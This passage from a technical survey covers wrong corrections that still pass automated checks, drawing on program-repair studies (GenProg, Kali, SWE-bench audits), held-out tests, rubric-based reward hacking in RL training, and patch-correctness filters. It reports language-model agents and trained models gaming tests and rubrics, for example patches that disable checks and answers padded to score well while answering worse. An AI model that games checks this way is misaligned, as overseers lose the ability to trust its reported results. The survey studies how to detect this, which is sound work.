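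| Hard prompts, one attempt | 71 | 48 | 67% |
| Easy prompts, up to 20 attempts | 500 | 13 | 3% |
| Hard prompts, up to 20 attempts | 477 | 318 | 67% |

Retrying raises the share of accepted corrections that are wrong from 12% after one attempt to 34% after twenty. The share doesn't change within the easy prompts or within the hard ones. But easy prompts mostly pass on the first attempt, so nearly all the corrections that retrying adds come from hard prompts, where errors are more common. Hard prompts supply 15% of the dataset after one attempt and 49% after twenty. Of the prompts that the reviser can never get right, 88% still have an accepted correction after twenty attempts, and all of those corrections are wrong.

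These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the check is equally reliable on every prompt. Real attempts don't fit these assumptions well. Smith and colleagues ran GenProg 20 times on each of 3,112 repair tasks, and 25.9% of the runs produced a patch that passed. If every run had the same chance of passing, nearly all the tasks would have had a passing patch after 20 runs, but only 45.9% did. Some tasks are easy to pass and others almost impossible, whether or not the patches are correct. Similarly, if a reviser tends to make the same mistake on a prompt, retrying may never produce a pass when the check reliably detects that mistake, while the first attempt will pass when the check misses it.

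Retrying can also make the check less reliable. A reviser that sees why its last attempt failed can adjust the next one to satisfy the check without fixing the underlying problem, which raises $f$. Wu and colleagues point out that sampling many candidates gives a selector more chances to find both a valid fix and a candidate that exploits an incomplete check. Recording the number of attempts behind each accepted correction takes almost no effort and lets an auditor examine the late successes separately.

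### GenProg's patches and a tool that only removes code

Repair researchers first saw how many accepted patches could be wrong when Qi and colleagues re-ran 414 archived GenProg patches on the tests they had supposedly passed. Only 110 passed, and only 5 of those were correct.

Most of the other 304 were accepted because of faults in the test harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code. For the PHP interpreter, the test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter. A patch could therefore break the interpreter that was running its tests, and the harness counted some of the resulting crashes as passes. A judge model has a related weakness because its input includes the correction it is judging.

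The error rate depends on whether one counts patches or attempted bugs. Of the 110 GenProg patches that actually passed the tests, 95% were wrong. The other two tools in the study, RSRepair and AE, had error rates of 91% (40 of 44) and 89% (24 of 27). Ye and colleagues summarise the same study as showing overfitting rates of 92% to 98%. That range matches the share of attempted bugs for which each tool had no correct patch, which would include bugs for which it had no patch at all.

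Qi and colleagues then repaired the harness, added tests that exposed the faults in the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. In the formula, $p$ was at or near zero for these bugs, so once a stricter check rejected the wrong patches, there were none left to accept.

Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to deleting a single statement or block, or to inserting a single early return or exit. Such a patch can pass when the failing test is the only one that exercises a feature, because removing the feature also removes the failure. One group of patches deleted a faulty integer-overflow check from libtiff, which reopened a known security hole. Others broke everyday features that no test covered.

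The researchers built Kali to test how well a tool could do by only removing functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts an early return. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs, and correct patches for 3 of those 27. GenProg, which can also copy in code, found passing patches for 18 bugs and correct patches for 2. Passing these tests was therefore little evidence that a patch had restored the right behaviour.

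### Held-out tests and the search space

Smith and colleagues measured overfitting on 998 faulty student submissions for six homework assignments, each a short C program. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a test generator run on a reference solution produced most of the other. GenProg's median patch passed all of the instructor's tests that it was given but only 75% of the other suite. When a program already passed most of its tests, repair was at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them, which is similar to the pattern for revision when starting accuracy is high.

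The students' own fixes overfit too, and the difference in overfitting between their fixes and the tools' was not statistically significant. The students were beginners working on tiny programs, so the result is weak evidence about professional developers. It is still a reason to check human-written corrections as well as model-written ones.

Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, applied the same method to constraint-based tools like Nopol. They tested four variants on the homework programs and on entries from a programming contest, and counted a patch as overfitting if it failed at least one held-out test. On the homework programs, 75% of the patches from the main tool, Angelix, overfit. The 75% for GenProg is a different measure, the share of tests that a typical patch passed.

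Ye and colleagues give the overall result as 73% to 81%. Those two numbers match the averages over the four variants on each set of programs. The individual rates ranged from 54% (44 of 81 Angelix patches on the contest programs) to 87%, according to the counts that Le and colleagues report. Some of the patches that passed both suites may also be wrong, because held-out tests can miss faults.

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) examined the candidate patches from which a tool chooses, rather than only the patches it returns, as the earlier studies did. They varied the set of edits that two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, could consider for 69 bugs in large open-source programs. None of the resulting search spaces contained a correct patch for 45 of the bugs, or more than four correct patches for any bug. Patches that passed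 the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. For PHP, whose test suite was at least ten times larger than any other program's, the ratio was only tens to one.

The tools were wrong less often than a ratio of hundreds to one suggests, because they don't pick candidates at random. The basic search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the bugs. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of them with SPR, which orders candidates by hand-written rules, and for 15 with Prophet, which learned its ordering from past human fixes. Language models also favour some edits over others, so Long and Rinard's ratios don't apply to a reviser.

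Their result about larger search spaces is more useful to a dataset builder. When the tools were allowed more kinds of edit, the search space contained correct patches for more bugs, but the tools often found correct patches for fewer. They had more candidates to test in the time available, and more wrong patches passed the tests before the tools reached a correct one. A builder who samples more varied corrections and keeps the first to pass could have the same problem. Using a different criterion to rank the corrections that pass would avoid part of it.

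### Language-model patches on SWE-bench

In the SWE-bench benchmark, an agent receives the text of a real GitHub issue from a Python project, along with the project's code, and has to write a patch. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that developers hired by OpenAI screened for quality. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) audited 877 patches written by three language-model agents. Every patch had passed the benchmark's tests.

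The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the functional tests in each project, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed.

They then looked for differences that no existing test would show. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to compare the agent's patch with the developer's and write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%). A patch can behave differently from the developer's fix and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. The other 51 remained uncertain because the issue didn't specify the behaviour on which the two patches differed.

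The paper's headline estimate is that 11.0% of the passing patches are incorrect. It comes from three steps:

1. In the inspected sample, 22 of 77 patches were incorrect. If the same share holds for all 260, about 74 of them are incorrect.
2. Another 23 patches failed the wider developer tests, although PatchDiff had found no difference. Adding these gives about 97.
3. Dividing by 877 gives 11%.

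Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 9% to 14%. The uncertain patches matter more, because the estimate counts only certainly incorrect patches as wrong and so treats all 51 uncertain ones as correct. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give 31%. The estimate also counts the remaining 594 patches as correct, though for many of them the only evidence is that neither the developers' tests nor PatchDiff found a problem. Probably at least about a tenth of the patches were wrong, and for many more the issue text isn't enough to tell.

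The faults differ from GenProg's. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, and 6 fixed it only in part. Across all 77, behaviour differed because the agent's patch added something in 21 cases and because it left something out in only 4. Faulty additions explained 8 of the 22 incorrect patches. GPT-4-turbo's unrequested remark about Paris as a culinary capital is the same kind of change, and a check that covers only the original complaint would miss both the remark and the faulty additions.

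*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared 251 passing patches from an earlier agent, SWE-Agent with GPT-4, with the developers' fixes. It classed 32 as incorrect, 37 as incomplete and 9 as changing the wrong files or functions, so 78 (31%) passed only because the tests were weak. In another 82 cases, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. The paper calls both groups "suspicious" fixes, 64% of the total, but a patch that copies a leaked solution may well be correct. A dataset builder who only wants correct patches could therefore keep many of these, even though the leaks are a problem for measuring an agent's ability.

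In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), Shehada, Feng and colleagues repaired memory errors in the Linux kernel. A patch passed if the patched kernel survived ten minutes of programs known to trigger the crash. Of 31 randomly chosen patches that passed, they judged 10 plausibly correct, 7 helpful but short of the root cause, and 14 wrong. "Plausibly correct" means that a patch follows the same logic as the developer's fix, a stricter standard than passing the tests. But a patch could count as wrong merely because it looked nothing like the developer's fix. With only 31 patches, the true share of wrong ones could also be anywhere from about 29% to 62%.

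Shehada and colleagues also show how a check can accept a wrong patch by chance. Around a third of the bugs don't crash the kernel every time. An earlier system, kGym, tested each patch on one virtual machine and reported a success rate of 5.38%. When Shehada and colleagues tested its approach on 26 machines at once, the rate fell to 1.4%, and they attribute the drop to the unreliable crashes. A judge model whose verdict changes from run to run can also accept a wrong correction by chance, especially if the builder keeps retrying.

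Giving the model a summary of each failure and letting it try again raised the share of bugs with a passing patch from 21.67% to 37.76%. Correctness was broken down by agent, not by attempt, so it is unclear whether patches that passed on later attempts were wrong more often.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The share counted as wrong ranges from 11% to 95% across these studies. Each study measures something different, as the table shows, so averaging the shares would not give a meaningful figure for "patches that pass tests".

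| Study | Patches that passed | What counted as wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 110 from GenProg | Researchers' analysis, with a test exposing each fault | 95% |
| Le and colleagues | 81 from Angelix, contest programs | Failing at least one held-out test | 54% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | Failing the wider tests, or certainly incorrect on inspection (extrapolated) | 11% |
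| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from one agent | Incorrect, incomplete or misplaced compared with the developer's fix | 31% |
| Shehada and colleagues | 31 sampled kernel patches | Little similarity to the developer's fix | 45% |

An average over these rows would mostly reflect how many patches each team examined. Wu and colleagues, who audited 39 sources on patch correctness, decline to compute a pooled rate for this reason. They warn in particular about samples that a filter has already enriched with suspicious patches. Wang and colleagues, for example, inspected 77 patches that PatchDiff had flagged and found 29% of them incorrect. Averaging that with the 31% from SWE-Bench+ would mix a rate among flagged patches with a rate among all passing patches.

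Even if studies defined "wrong" identically, their rates would differ because their candidates differ. In the formula, the share of accepted corrections that are wrong can be 1% or 67% for the same check, depending on how often the generator is right. Aleithan and colleagues also examined 112 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified and classed 25 (22%) as incorrect or incomplete, twice the rate that Wang and colleagues estimated on the same benchmark. Their agent passed the tests on 22% of the tasks, while the three newer agents passed on 53% to 62%. A weaker generator should have a higher share of wrong patches among those that pass, but the two teams also graded differently, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Audits that use strengthened tests, or that ask a project's maintainers whether they would merge a patch, use still other definitions of "wrong".

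A builder therefore can't reuse any of these numbers, least of all for prose. The direct way to find the share of accepted corrections that are wrong is to grade a random sample of them, with separate samples for easy and hard prompts. The formula helps predict how that share will change when the prompts, the reviser or the check changes.

### Deleting a claim instead of correcting it

Language models sometimes write patches much like Kali's. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a mathematics library wrongly rejected a point with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in the mode where the error occurred. This removed the error, but the library then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

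The closest equivalent in text is a revision that removes a criticised claim instead of correcting it. In the Paris exchange, a reviser could remove the contradiction between the two restaurant counts by omitting both. A script that compares every stated count with the table would then find nothing wrong, and neither would a critic that had flagged the contradiction. But the user would learn less than from a revision that gave the count as three.

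This comparison is an inference from program repair, since none of the repair studies above examined revisions of prose or estimated how often revisers make this kind of deletion. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied added behaviour more often than they left it out, which suggests that deletion may be a smaller part of the problem for language models than it was for GenProg. Prose may be different, because a paragraph still reads well without one of its sentences, whereas deleting a line of code often breaks something that a test would catch.

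Deletion isn't always a mistake. Some of Kali's patches were correct, and a response should lose a claim that the model invented and the user doesn't need. Deletion is a mistake when it removes information the prompt calls for. A check that only looks for false or unsupported claims can't distinguish these cases, because even an empty response would pass. Requiring the answer to give the number of Paris restaurants as three would catch the deletion. EAVer's training pairs have a similar safeguard, since they correct wrong labels in both directions.

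A builder can also test the check with a reviser that, like Kali, only deletes. A short script removes each criticised sentence and submits the result as a correction. If many of these corrections pass on prompts where the deleted information was needed, the check will also accept a real reviser's omissions.

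## Checking corrections with tests the generator has not seen

Program repair researchers withhold some tests so that a tool can't adapt its patches to them. A *held-out check* is a test or criterion that wasn't used to generate or select the candidate, and a *visible check* is one that was.

### How a held-out check becomes visible

In the largest-integer example, `best = -1` passes both visible tests but fails on the held-out list `[-7, -4]`. Suppose the builder reports this failure to the repair tool and lets it continue. The tool tries −2 and −3, which also fail, and then −4, which passes all three tests. The function is still wrong for lists such as `[-9, -6]`. The third test showed that the original patch was wrong, but the tool then searched for a constant that would pass that test, so passing it is only weak evidence that the function works on other lists.

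The tool had no access to the list and received only a failure result for each attempt. Wu and colleagues therefore count repeated pass/fail results as feedback, along with failure messages and coverage traces, and conclude that a test that supplied any of these can't serve as unseen validation. Selection has the same effect. If a builder samples eight corrections and keeps the one with the highest rubric score, the rubric is a visible check even though the reviser was never given it.

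When a check is the final filter, every correction that remains has passed it, including any wrong ones. Estimating the error rate of the remaining corrections therefore requires a different check.

If one model writes both the correction and the hidden test, it may misread the prompt the same way both times, so keeping a test hidden doesn't make it fully independent. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of who could see a test and where its expected answers came from.

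### Refining patches against generated tests

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues measured what happens when a model revises patches to pass tests it can see. They used the 449 issues in *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024), a benchmark of real Python projects. For each issue, a tool called Agentless wrote a patch, and another called e-Otter++ wrote a test from the issue and the old code. The developers' tests stayed hidden until the end.

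When a patch failed its generated test, a language model received the test, the execution logs and hints about the fault, then revised the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers ran the whole experiment with two models.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the generated test before refinement | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed withheld tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
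| Passed the generated test after refinement | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed withheld tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |
| Passed only because of refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed withheld tests | 14 (64%) | 13 (59%) |

The overall rates rose by only about three or four points because most of the passing patches had never needed refinement. More than half of those that did need it were wrong. Some of this difference would exist even without overfitting to the visible test, because the patches that went to refinement had already failed once and so probably came from harder issues. The same is probably true of corrections accepted after many retries.

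Ahmed and colleagues also tried telling the model only whether the test had passed. With Claude, 18 patches passed after refinement, and 13 of them failed the withheld tests. When they also removed the hints, 14 patches passed, and 8 of them were wrong. The numbers are too small to show a clear difference between the three error rates. Hiding the contents of the test therefore gave little protection, but the experiment can't show whether the pass/fail signal caused the overfitting or the issues were just hard.

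In one case, a patch did become too narrow. A reported bug in the web framework Django caused an administration page to display the value `{"foo": "bar"}` with single quotes. The generated test checked exactly that value. The refined patch converted values to JSON, a standard data format, and showed a blank placeholder whenever the conversion failed. The developers' tests included a dictionary that JSON can't represent and required the page to show it in its ordinary Python form.

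The generated tests were also unreliable. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that e-Otter++ with Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix for 63.0% of these issues. On the rest, a model trying to pass the test may move away from the right behaviour. With Claude, 8 of the 22 newly passing patches also passed the withheld tests. One of the eight had already done so before refinement, and refinement broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five correct patches.

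Better visible tests reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the researchers revealed the developers' tests for the issue, some patches that passed them still broke existing behaviour covered by other tests: 13 of 223 for Claude (5.8%) and 22 of 194 for GPT-4o (11.3%). A builder who gives the reviser an excellent description of the fault still needs to check separately for new errors.

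### Comparing a patch with the developer's fix

Repair researchers have also built checks to run after a patch passes the visible tests. The most direct kind searches for inputs on which the patch behaves differently from the developer's fix.

*Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation* (Xin and Reiss, 2017) introduced DiffTGen, which generates such inputs and leaves an oracle, usually a person, to decide whether each difference is a fault. Xin and Reiss ran it on 89 patches, 79 of which they considered likely to be overfitting. DiffTGen found tests that exposed 39 of the 79, leaving the other 40 unresolved.

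Ye and colleagues automated the verdict too, with a method called random testing with ground truth (RGT). It has four steps:

1. Run two test generators on the developer's fixed program, 30 times each with different random seeds. The tests record the program's outputs and errors as the expected results.
2. Run every test three times on that same program and discard any that fail, because their results are unstable.
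3. Run the remaining tests on the machine-written patch.
4. Label the patch overfitting if any test fails.

The evaluation of RGT covered 638 patches from 14 repair tools. Earlier researchers had labelled 381 of these overfitting, and RGT caught 274 of them (72%), while DiffTGen caught 143. One reason for the gap is that DiffTGen compares values inside the two programs, so it has nothing to compare when a patch crashes before producing any. RGT treats the crash as a difference. RGT also had more time to search for inputs, so the crashes may not account for the whole gap. RGT caught only 9 of 37 overfitting patches in a JavaScript compiler whose code the generated tests barely reached.

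RGT also flagged 16 of the 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. On inspection, ten of the 16 labels were wrong, and the patches' original authors agreed. Two of the ten mislabelled patches inserted the right statement slightly too early, which made the program run out of memory on certain inputs, and someone reading the code would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

The other six were false alarms:

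- One test set a numerical tolerance to a negative number, which makes no sense in that program.
- Two patches raised the right error from a different function.
- One patch calculated 15.104412573075518 where the developer's version looked up a stored value ending in 516.
- In two cases the developer's fix was itself imperfect. One of the "wrong" patches reported an invalid value that the developer's version silently ignored.

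Ye and colleagues report a false-rejection rate of 6 of 257, or 2.3%. But 160 of the 257 patches had the same code as the developer's fix, so RGT had almost no chance of rejecting them. Without those 160 and the ten patches that were wrong, the rate is 6 of 87, or about 7%. This rate is more relevant to corrections because they almost never match a reference word for word.

### Checks that work without a reference

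Many corrections have no reference answer, and neither do most bugs that repair tools are used on in practice. Opad, a tool for C programs, generates inputs and looks for crashes and memory errors, which are faults regardless of what the program is meant to do. The thesis *Filtering overfitted automatically-generated patches by using automated test generation* describes the same approach and compares the patched program with the buggy one, so failures that were already present need not count against the patch.

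Wu and colleagues report that Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches. But when Opad's developers built it into the repair tool SPR, so that SPR could keep searching after a rejection, SPR correctly repaired only one more bug. As with GenProg, rejecting wrong patches helps little if the tool can't find correct ones.

The result also depends on which faults the patches contain. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2018), Xiong, Liu and colleagues adapted Opad to Java, which already prevents most memory errors. The adapted version caught none of 110 incorrect patches with up to 20 generated tests per patch, and 3 with up to 50.

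Xiong and colleagues developed a different check, PATCH-SIM. It rests on the idea that a correct patch should change what happens in the failing tests and leave the passing tests much as they were. PATCH-SIM records the sequence of statements that each test executes before and after the patch. The distance between two sequences $a$ and $b$ is

$$
d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)|}{\max(|a|,|b|)} ,
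$$

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest list of statements that appears in the same order in both. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if any passing test changes by 0.25 or more, or if some passing test changes at least as much as the failing tests do on average. It also generates new inputs. Since these have no expected answers, it treats each one as passing or failing according to which existing test it most resembles when run on the buggy program.

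In one example, a Java version of Kali patched a chart library by making its drawing function return immediately. The tests checked only that drawing raised no error, so they all passed. PATCH-SIM rejected the patch because a test that used to draw a chart now skipped the drawing code.

PATCH-SIM removed 62 of the 110 incorrect patches from repair tools and kept all 29 correct ones. Keeping all 29 is limited evidence that it rarely rejects correct patches, because a check that wrongly rejected one in ten would still keep them all about 5% of the time. When Xiong and colleagues ran PATCH-SIM on 194 fixes by developers, it rejected 16 (8.2%). In ten of these, the program behaved almost the same as before but ran different code to get its result. Developers' fixes were more complex than the tools' patches, which made PATCH-SIM more likely to reject them.

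A builder can also record the old program's outputs on new inputs and require the patch to preserve them. Wu and colleagues report that UnsatGuided, a tool that does this, reduced regressions in 16 of the 19 relevant cases. Preserving old behaviour protects what already worked but does little to correct the fault itself, and UnsatGuided made incomplete fixes better in two cases and worse in two.

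### Stronger tests and false rejections

Before adding tests, a builder should check that the results of the existing ones are recorded correctly. In *UTBoost* (2025), Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-bench often parsed its test logs incorrectly. The benchmark uses short text-matching rules to extract each test's name and result. In one Django task, the log entry for a test ran over two lines, and the benchmark recorded the second line, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name, so it had no reliable record of whether the real test had passed.

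After correcting the rules, the researchers found 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmarks had wrongly marked as passing. The two benchmarks share some tasks, so the counts may overlap. A script that extracts verdicts from a judge model's free-text replies can fail in the same way, for example by taking "pass" from a sentence that explains why the response doesn't pass.

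Yu, Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write new tests, and flagged any patch that behaved differently from the developer's fix on those tests. Two of the researchers reviewed the differences by hand and concluded that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate tests.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method and found inadequate tests in 251 of the same 500 tasks. GPT-5 first writes tests for code that the developer's fix affects. It then writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass the tests, and adds tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed the benchmark. This is well above the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated with PatchDiff, though the samples and methods differ.

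Some tests required details that only the developer's fix happened to have. To prevent this, a model looks for tests that are too specific and rewrites them, and the system loosens tests that reject variants of the developer's fix judged equivalent. Even so, when the researchers inspected all 500 tasks, they found such tests in 53 and had to revise or remove them.

Yu, Cao and colleagues found a faulty added test in 53 of 500 tasks. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it does not measure the share of correct patches that the tests rejected. That share is unknown, and there is some reason for concern about it. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, so these 11% of tasks produced 23% of the rejections even after the researchers had corrected the faulty tests. The issues in these tasks may have been especially easy to get wrong, or some of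 the revised tests may still be too strict. The researchers examined 100 rejected patches by hand, but they sorted them by type of error and had no category for correct patches.

One of their examples is a Django issue about changing how the software passes a database password to another program. The developer's fix converts the password to text first, and 25 patches that omitted this step passed the original test but failed a new one with a numeric password. Whether these patches are wrong depends on the narrow question of whether a number is a valid password setting. The developer's conversion suggests that it is, but a careful engineer working from the issue alone might not have handled numeric passwords.

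OpenAI found similar problems in its own audit of SWE-bench Verified, which Wu and colleagues summarise. It selected 138 of the 500 tasks, all tasks that models had solved inconsistently over repeated runs, and had experienced engineers review each at least six times. The reviewers found tests that accepted only one implementation, and tests for requirements that the issue never mentioned. Because OpenAI chose tasks on which models struggled, the audit doesn't show how common these faults are across the whole benchmark. But 93 developers had already screened these tasks for such faults, and that round of screening didn't remove them all.

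Filtering with generated tests can also discard most of the correct patches. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with SWT-Bench, a benchmark for generated tests, in which this filtering kept only 20% of the correct patches, and 47.8% of the patches it kept were correct. A dataset builder with plenty of candidates might accept this loss, but the remaining corrections could be unrepresentative, with too many easy prompts or too many answers whose wording happens to fit the test.

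Checking new tests against several good solutions instead of one helps catch tests that are too strict. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), Chambon, Zheng and colleagues generated up to 150 candidate tests for each competitive programming problem and kept only those on which human solutions gave the same output. They point out that a new failure may mean the test is invalid, an old label is wrong or the problem is unsuitable. Their filters removed tests, relabelled solutions and cut the number of problems from 12,275 to 2,723. Agreement between solutions still doesn't prove that a test is correct, since several people can make the same mistake.

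### Visible and withheld criteria in text

For open-ended responses, the closest equivalent to a test suite is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model marks as met or not met. Three studies from 2026 trained models to score well on rubrics and then graded the results with a method not used in training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the largest divergence between scores on training-like criteria and scores on held-out ones. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. The same judge model applied both sets, so the difference comes from the criteria, not the judge.

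The training reward added up points for each criterion, so the model could make up for missing the main decision by including many easier items. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text. Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore the score, so length alone did not explain the drop.

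The researchers could see this weakness before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A dataset builder can run the same experiment on a rubric in an afternoon. It is similar to testing a check with a reviser that only deletes.

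The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 36.8 when a group of related criteria earned points only if all of them held, but it was still far below the untrained model's. Judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers but the trained model's writing and dialogue.

A rubric can also fail because the judge applies it badly. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a weaker judge and periodically had a stronger judge mark the same answers on the same criteria. On difficult medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. After about 240 training steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%.

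They then removed a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. On science questions, the stronger judge's score then fell by 16.4 to 18.0 points, instead of 21.5. The modest improvement makes sense because the selection changed at every step, so the model eventually trained on all the criteria.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separate errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They measured how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. Even with the stronger judge, judges that weren't given a rubric preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers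 had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant, and the rubric mostly rewarded completeness. A better training judge therefore reduces errors in applying the criteria, but doesn't fix a rubric that leaves out important ones.

These experiments trained a model's weights over hundreds of steps. A reviser that reads a rubric and makes a few attempts at one response is under much less pressure to exploit the rubric, so we can't expect drops of the same size. But the drops are still a good reason not to use the same criteria both to guide a revision and to judge it.

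### Held-out checks for corrections

A builder can adapt most of these methods to prose, though the repair studies give no error rates for the adapted versions.

Before any corrections exist, someone other than the reviser writes a rubric from the prompt and withholds a random subset of its items from the reviser. In the Paris example, the reviser might see the rule about the restaurant count but not the rule that every claim must come from the table. GPT-4-turbo's correction would pass the first rule and fail the second.

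Items that ask for the same thing need to be withheld or shown together. If two items repeat a requirement and each is independently withheld half the time, the reviser still sees at least one of them 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues group similar criteria for this reason. It also helps to judge each requirement separately but accept a correction only if it meets all the essential ones. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 36% of the credits their panel rejected came from criteria with several parts, where the judge had accepted an answer that satisfied only some of the parts.

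The builder can also leak the withheld items. If the builder studies the failures and rewrites the reviser's instructions to prevent them, the next run will need new items, because the instructions now contain information about the old ones.

**Reference answers.** When a good answer is already available, a judge can compare the correction with it and list any contradictions or omissions. As with DiffTGen, a reviewer then decides whether each difference is an error. For example, "60% of the five restaurants are in Paris" agrees with the reference "three of the five restaurants are in Paris", but a simple text comparison would reject it. Testing the comparison on several independently written good answers shows how often it rejects acceptable ones.

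**Claim-by-claim fact checks** resemble Opad's crash tests, because a false claim is a fault whatever the ideal answer would be. The builder splits the correction into separate claims and checks each against the user's material or another trusted source. Checking the original response the same way shows which errors the reviser introduced and which it left in place. Like Opad, this check catches only certain kinds of fault. It would help a lot with a correction full of dates, but very little with one that gives accurate but unsuitable advice.

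A check based on PATCH-SIM would compare the uncriticised parts of the response before and after revision. A large change there deserves a second look, and the check would have flagged GPT-4-turbo's removal of the closing question. A large change shouldn't lead to automatic rejection, because a good revision may reorganise the whole answer, just as some developers' fixes reached the same result through different code.

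A paragraph about five particular restaurants can't be run on new inputs the way a repaired function can, but the builder can rerun the reviser on an altered version of the prompt and original response. If the new table has four Paris restaurants, the corrected answer should be four. If only the restaurants' names change, the count should stay the same. A reviser that answers three every time isn't using the table. This tests the reviser rather than the correction already in the dataset, which could be right by luck or wrong even if the reviser is reliable. If a correction contains a general method, such as a formula or a set of instructions, a reviewer can test the correction itself by applying the method to new numbers.

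## Filtering with classifiers, judges and reward models

When a correction can't be checked by running code or comparing it with a reference answer, the dataset builder has to estimate from the text whether it is right. Program repair researchers call the equivalent task patch correctness assessment. Most tools for it are filters that accept or reject each patch without requiring new tests with known answers.

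### How filters predict correctness

Static filters use only the code. Some reject patches that make a forbidden kind of edit, such as deleting a control statement. Others measure how similar the patched code is to the original, assuming that correct patches change little. "Naturalness" filters use a language model to measure how predictable the patched code is, and favour more predictable patches. ODS computes 202 hand-designed features, such as whether the patch changes a local variable or adds a null check, and feeds them to a classifier built from decision trees.

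Static filters are fast, but differences in wording can change their scores even when the patches behave the same. For example, replacing a condition with `false` has the same effect as deleting the block it guards. *Attention* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that three similarity-based filters gave very different scores to these two versions of one patch.

Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues (2023), in *Invalidator*, describe a filter that examines behaviour but runs only the existing tests. It uses a program called Daikon to record the values of variables as each method starts and ends, and to list properties that held on every run. These properties are called inferred invariants. Invalidator compares the invariants of the buggy program, the developer's fix and the patch, and rejects the patch in either of two cases:

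- An invariant that the buggy program and the developer's fix share on the passing tests is missing from the patched program.
- An invariant that the buggy program has on the failing tests, but the developer's fix does not, is still present in the patched program.

If neither rule applies, a trained classifier decides.

In one example, a routine in a Java mathematics library could loop forever. The developer made it stop once its answer had converged, but Kali inserted a return after the first pass. In both the buggy program and the developer's fix, the only invariant for the iteration counter was that it increased. In Kali's version, the counter always increased by exactly one, so Invalidator rejected the patch.

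Invalidator can still miss a fault that the tests never trigger. In the largest-integer example, `best = -1` returns the same answers as the correct function on both tests, so Daikon would find the same properties at the start and end of both functions. The published design also needs the developer's fix, and a dataset builder rarely has an equivalent.

ComPass, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, is a learned classifier that works from the code alone. Its training has three steps:

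1. Eighteen rewriting rules produce variants of each code snippet that differ in form but not in meaning, for example by renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.
2. BERT, a small language model, learns to represent such variants by similar vectors (lists of numbers) and different snippets by dissimilar ones. This step uses about 485,000 snippets and needs no labels.
3. The model then trains on patches labelled correct or overfitting. It combines the vectors for the buggy and patched code in several ways, such as subtracting one from the other, and estimates the probability that the patch is correct.

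ComPass classified 88% of 2,274 patches correctly in cross-validation, where the model classifying each patch had not trained on it. Accuracy fell to between 76% and 81% when the training data also excluded all other patches from the same project. One overfitting patch that ComPass accepted added a check for a missing value, which looked like a sensible precaution but could never run because the line just before it already handled missing values.

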